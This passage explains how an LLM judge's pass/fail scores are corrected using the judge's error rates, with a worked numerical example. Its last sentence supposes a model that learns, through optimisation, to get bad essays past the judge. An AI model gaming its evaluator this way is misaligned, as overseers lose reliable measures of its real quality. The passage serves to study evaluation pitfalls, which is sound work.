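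A different correction, for pass/fail scores, uses the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that its estimator stays unbiased when the test texts differ from the calibration texts, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Optimisation can change those rates. For example, if a judge passes 90% of good essays and 20% of bad ones before optimisation, and later passes 80% of the optimised essays, the correction implies that 86% of them are good. But if the model has learned to get 60% of its bad essays past the judge, only 67% are good.
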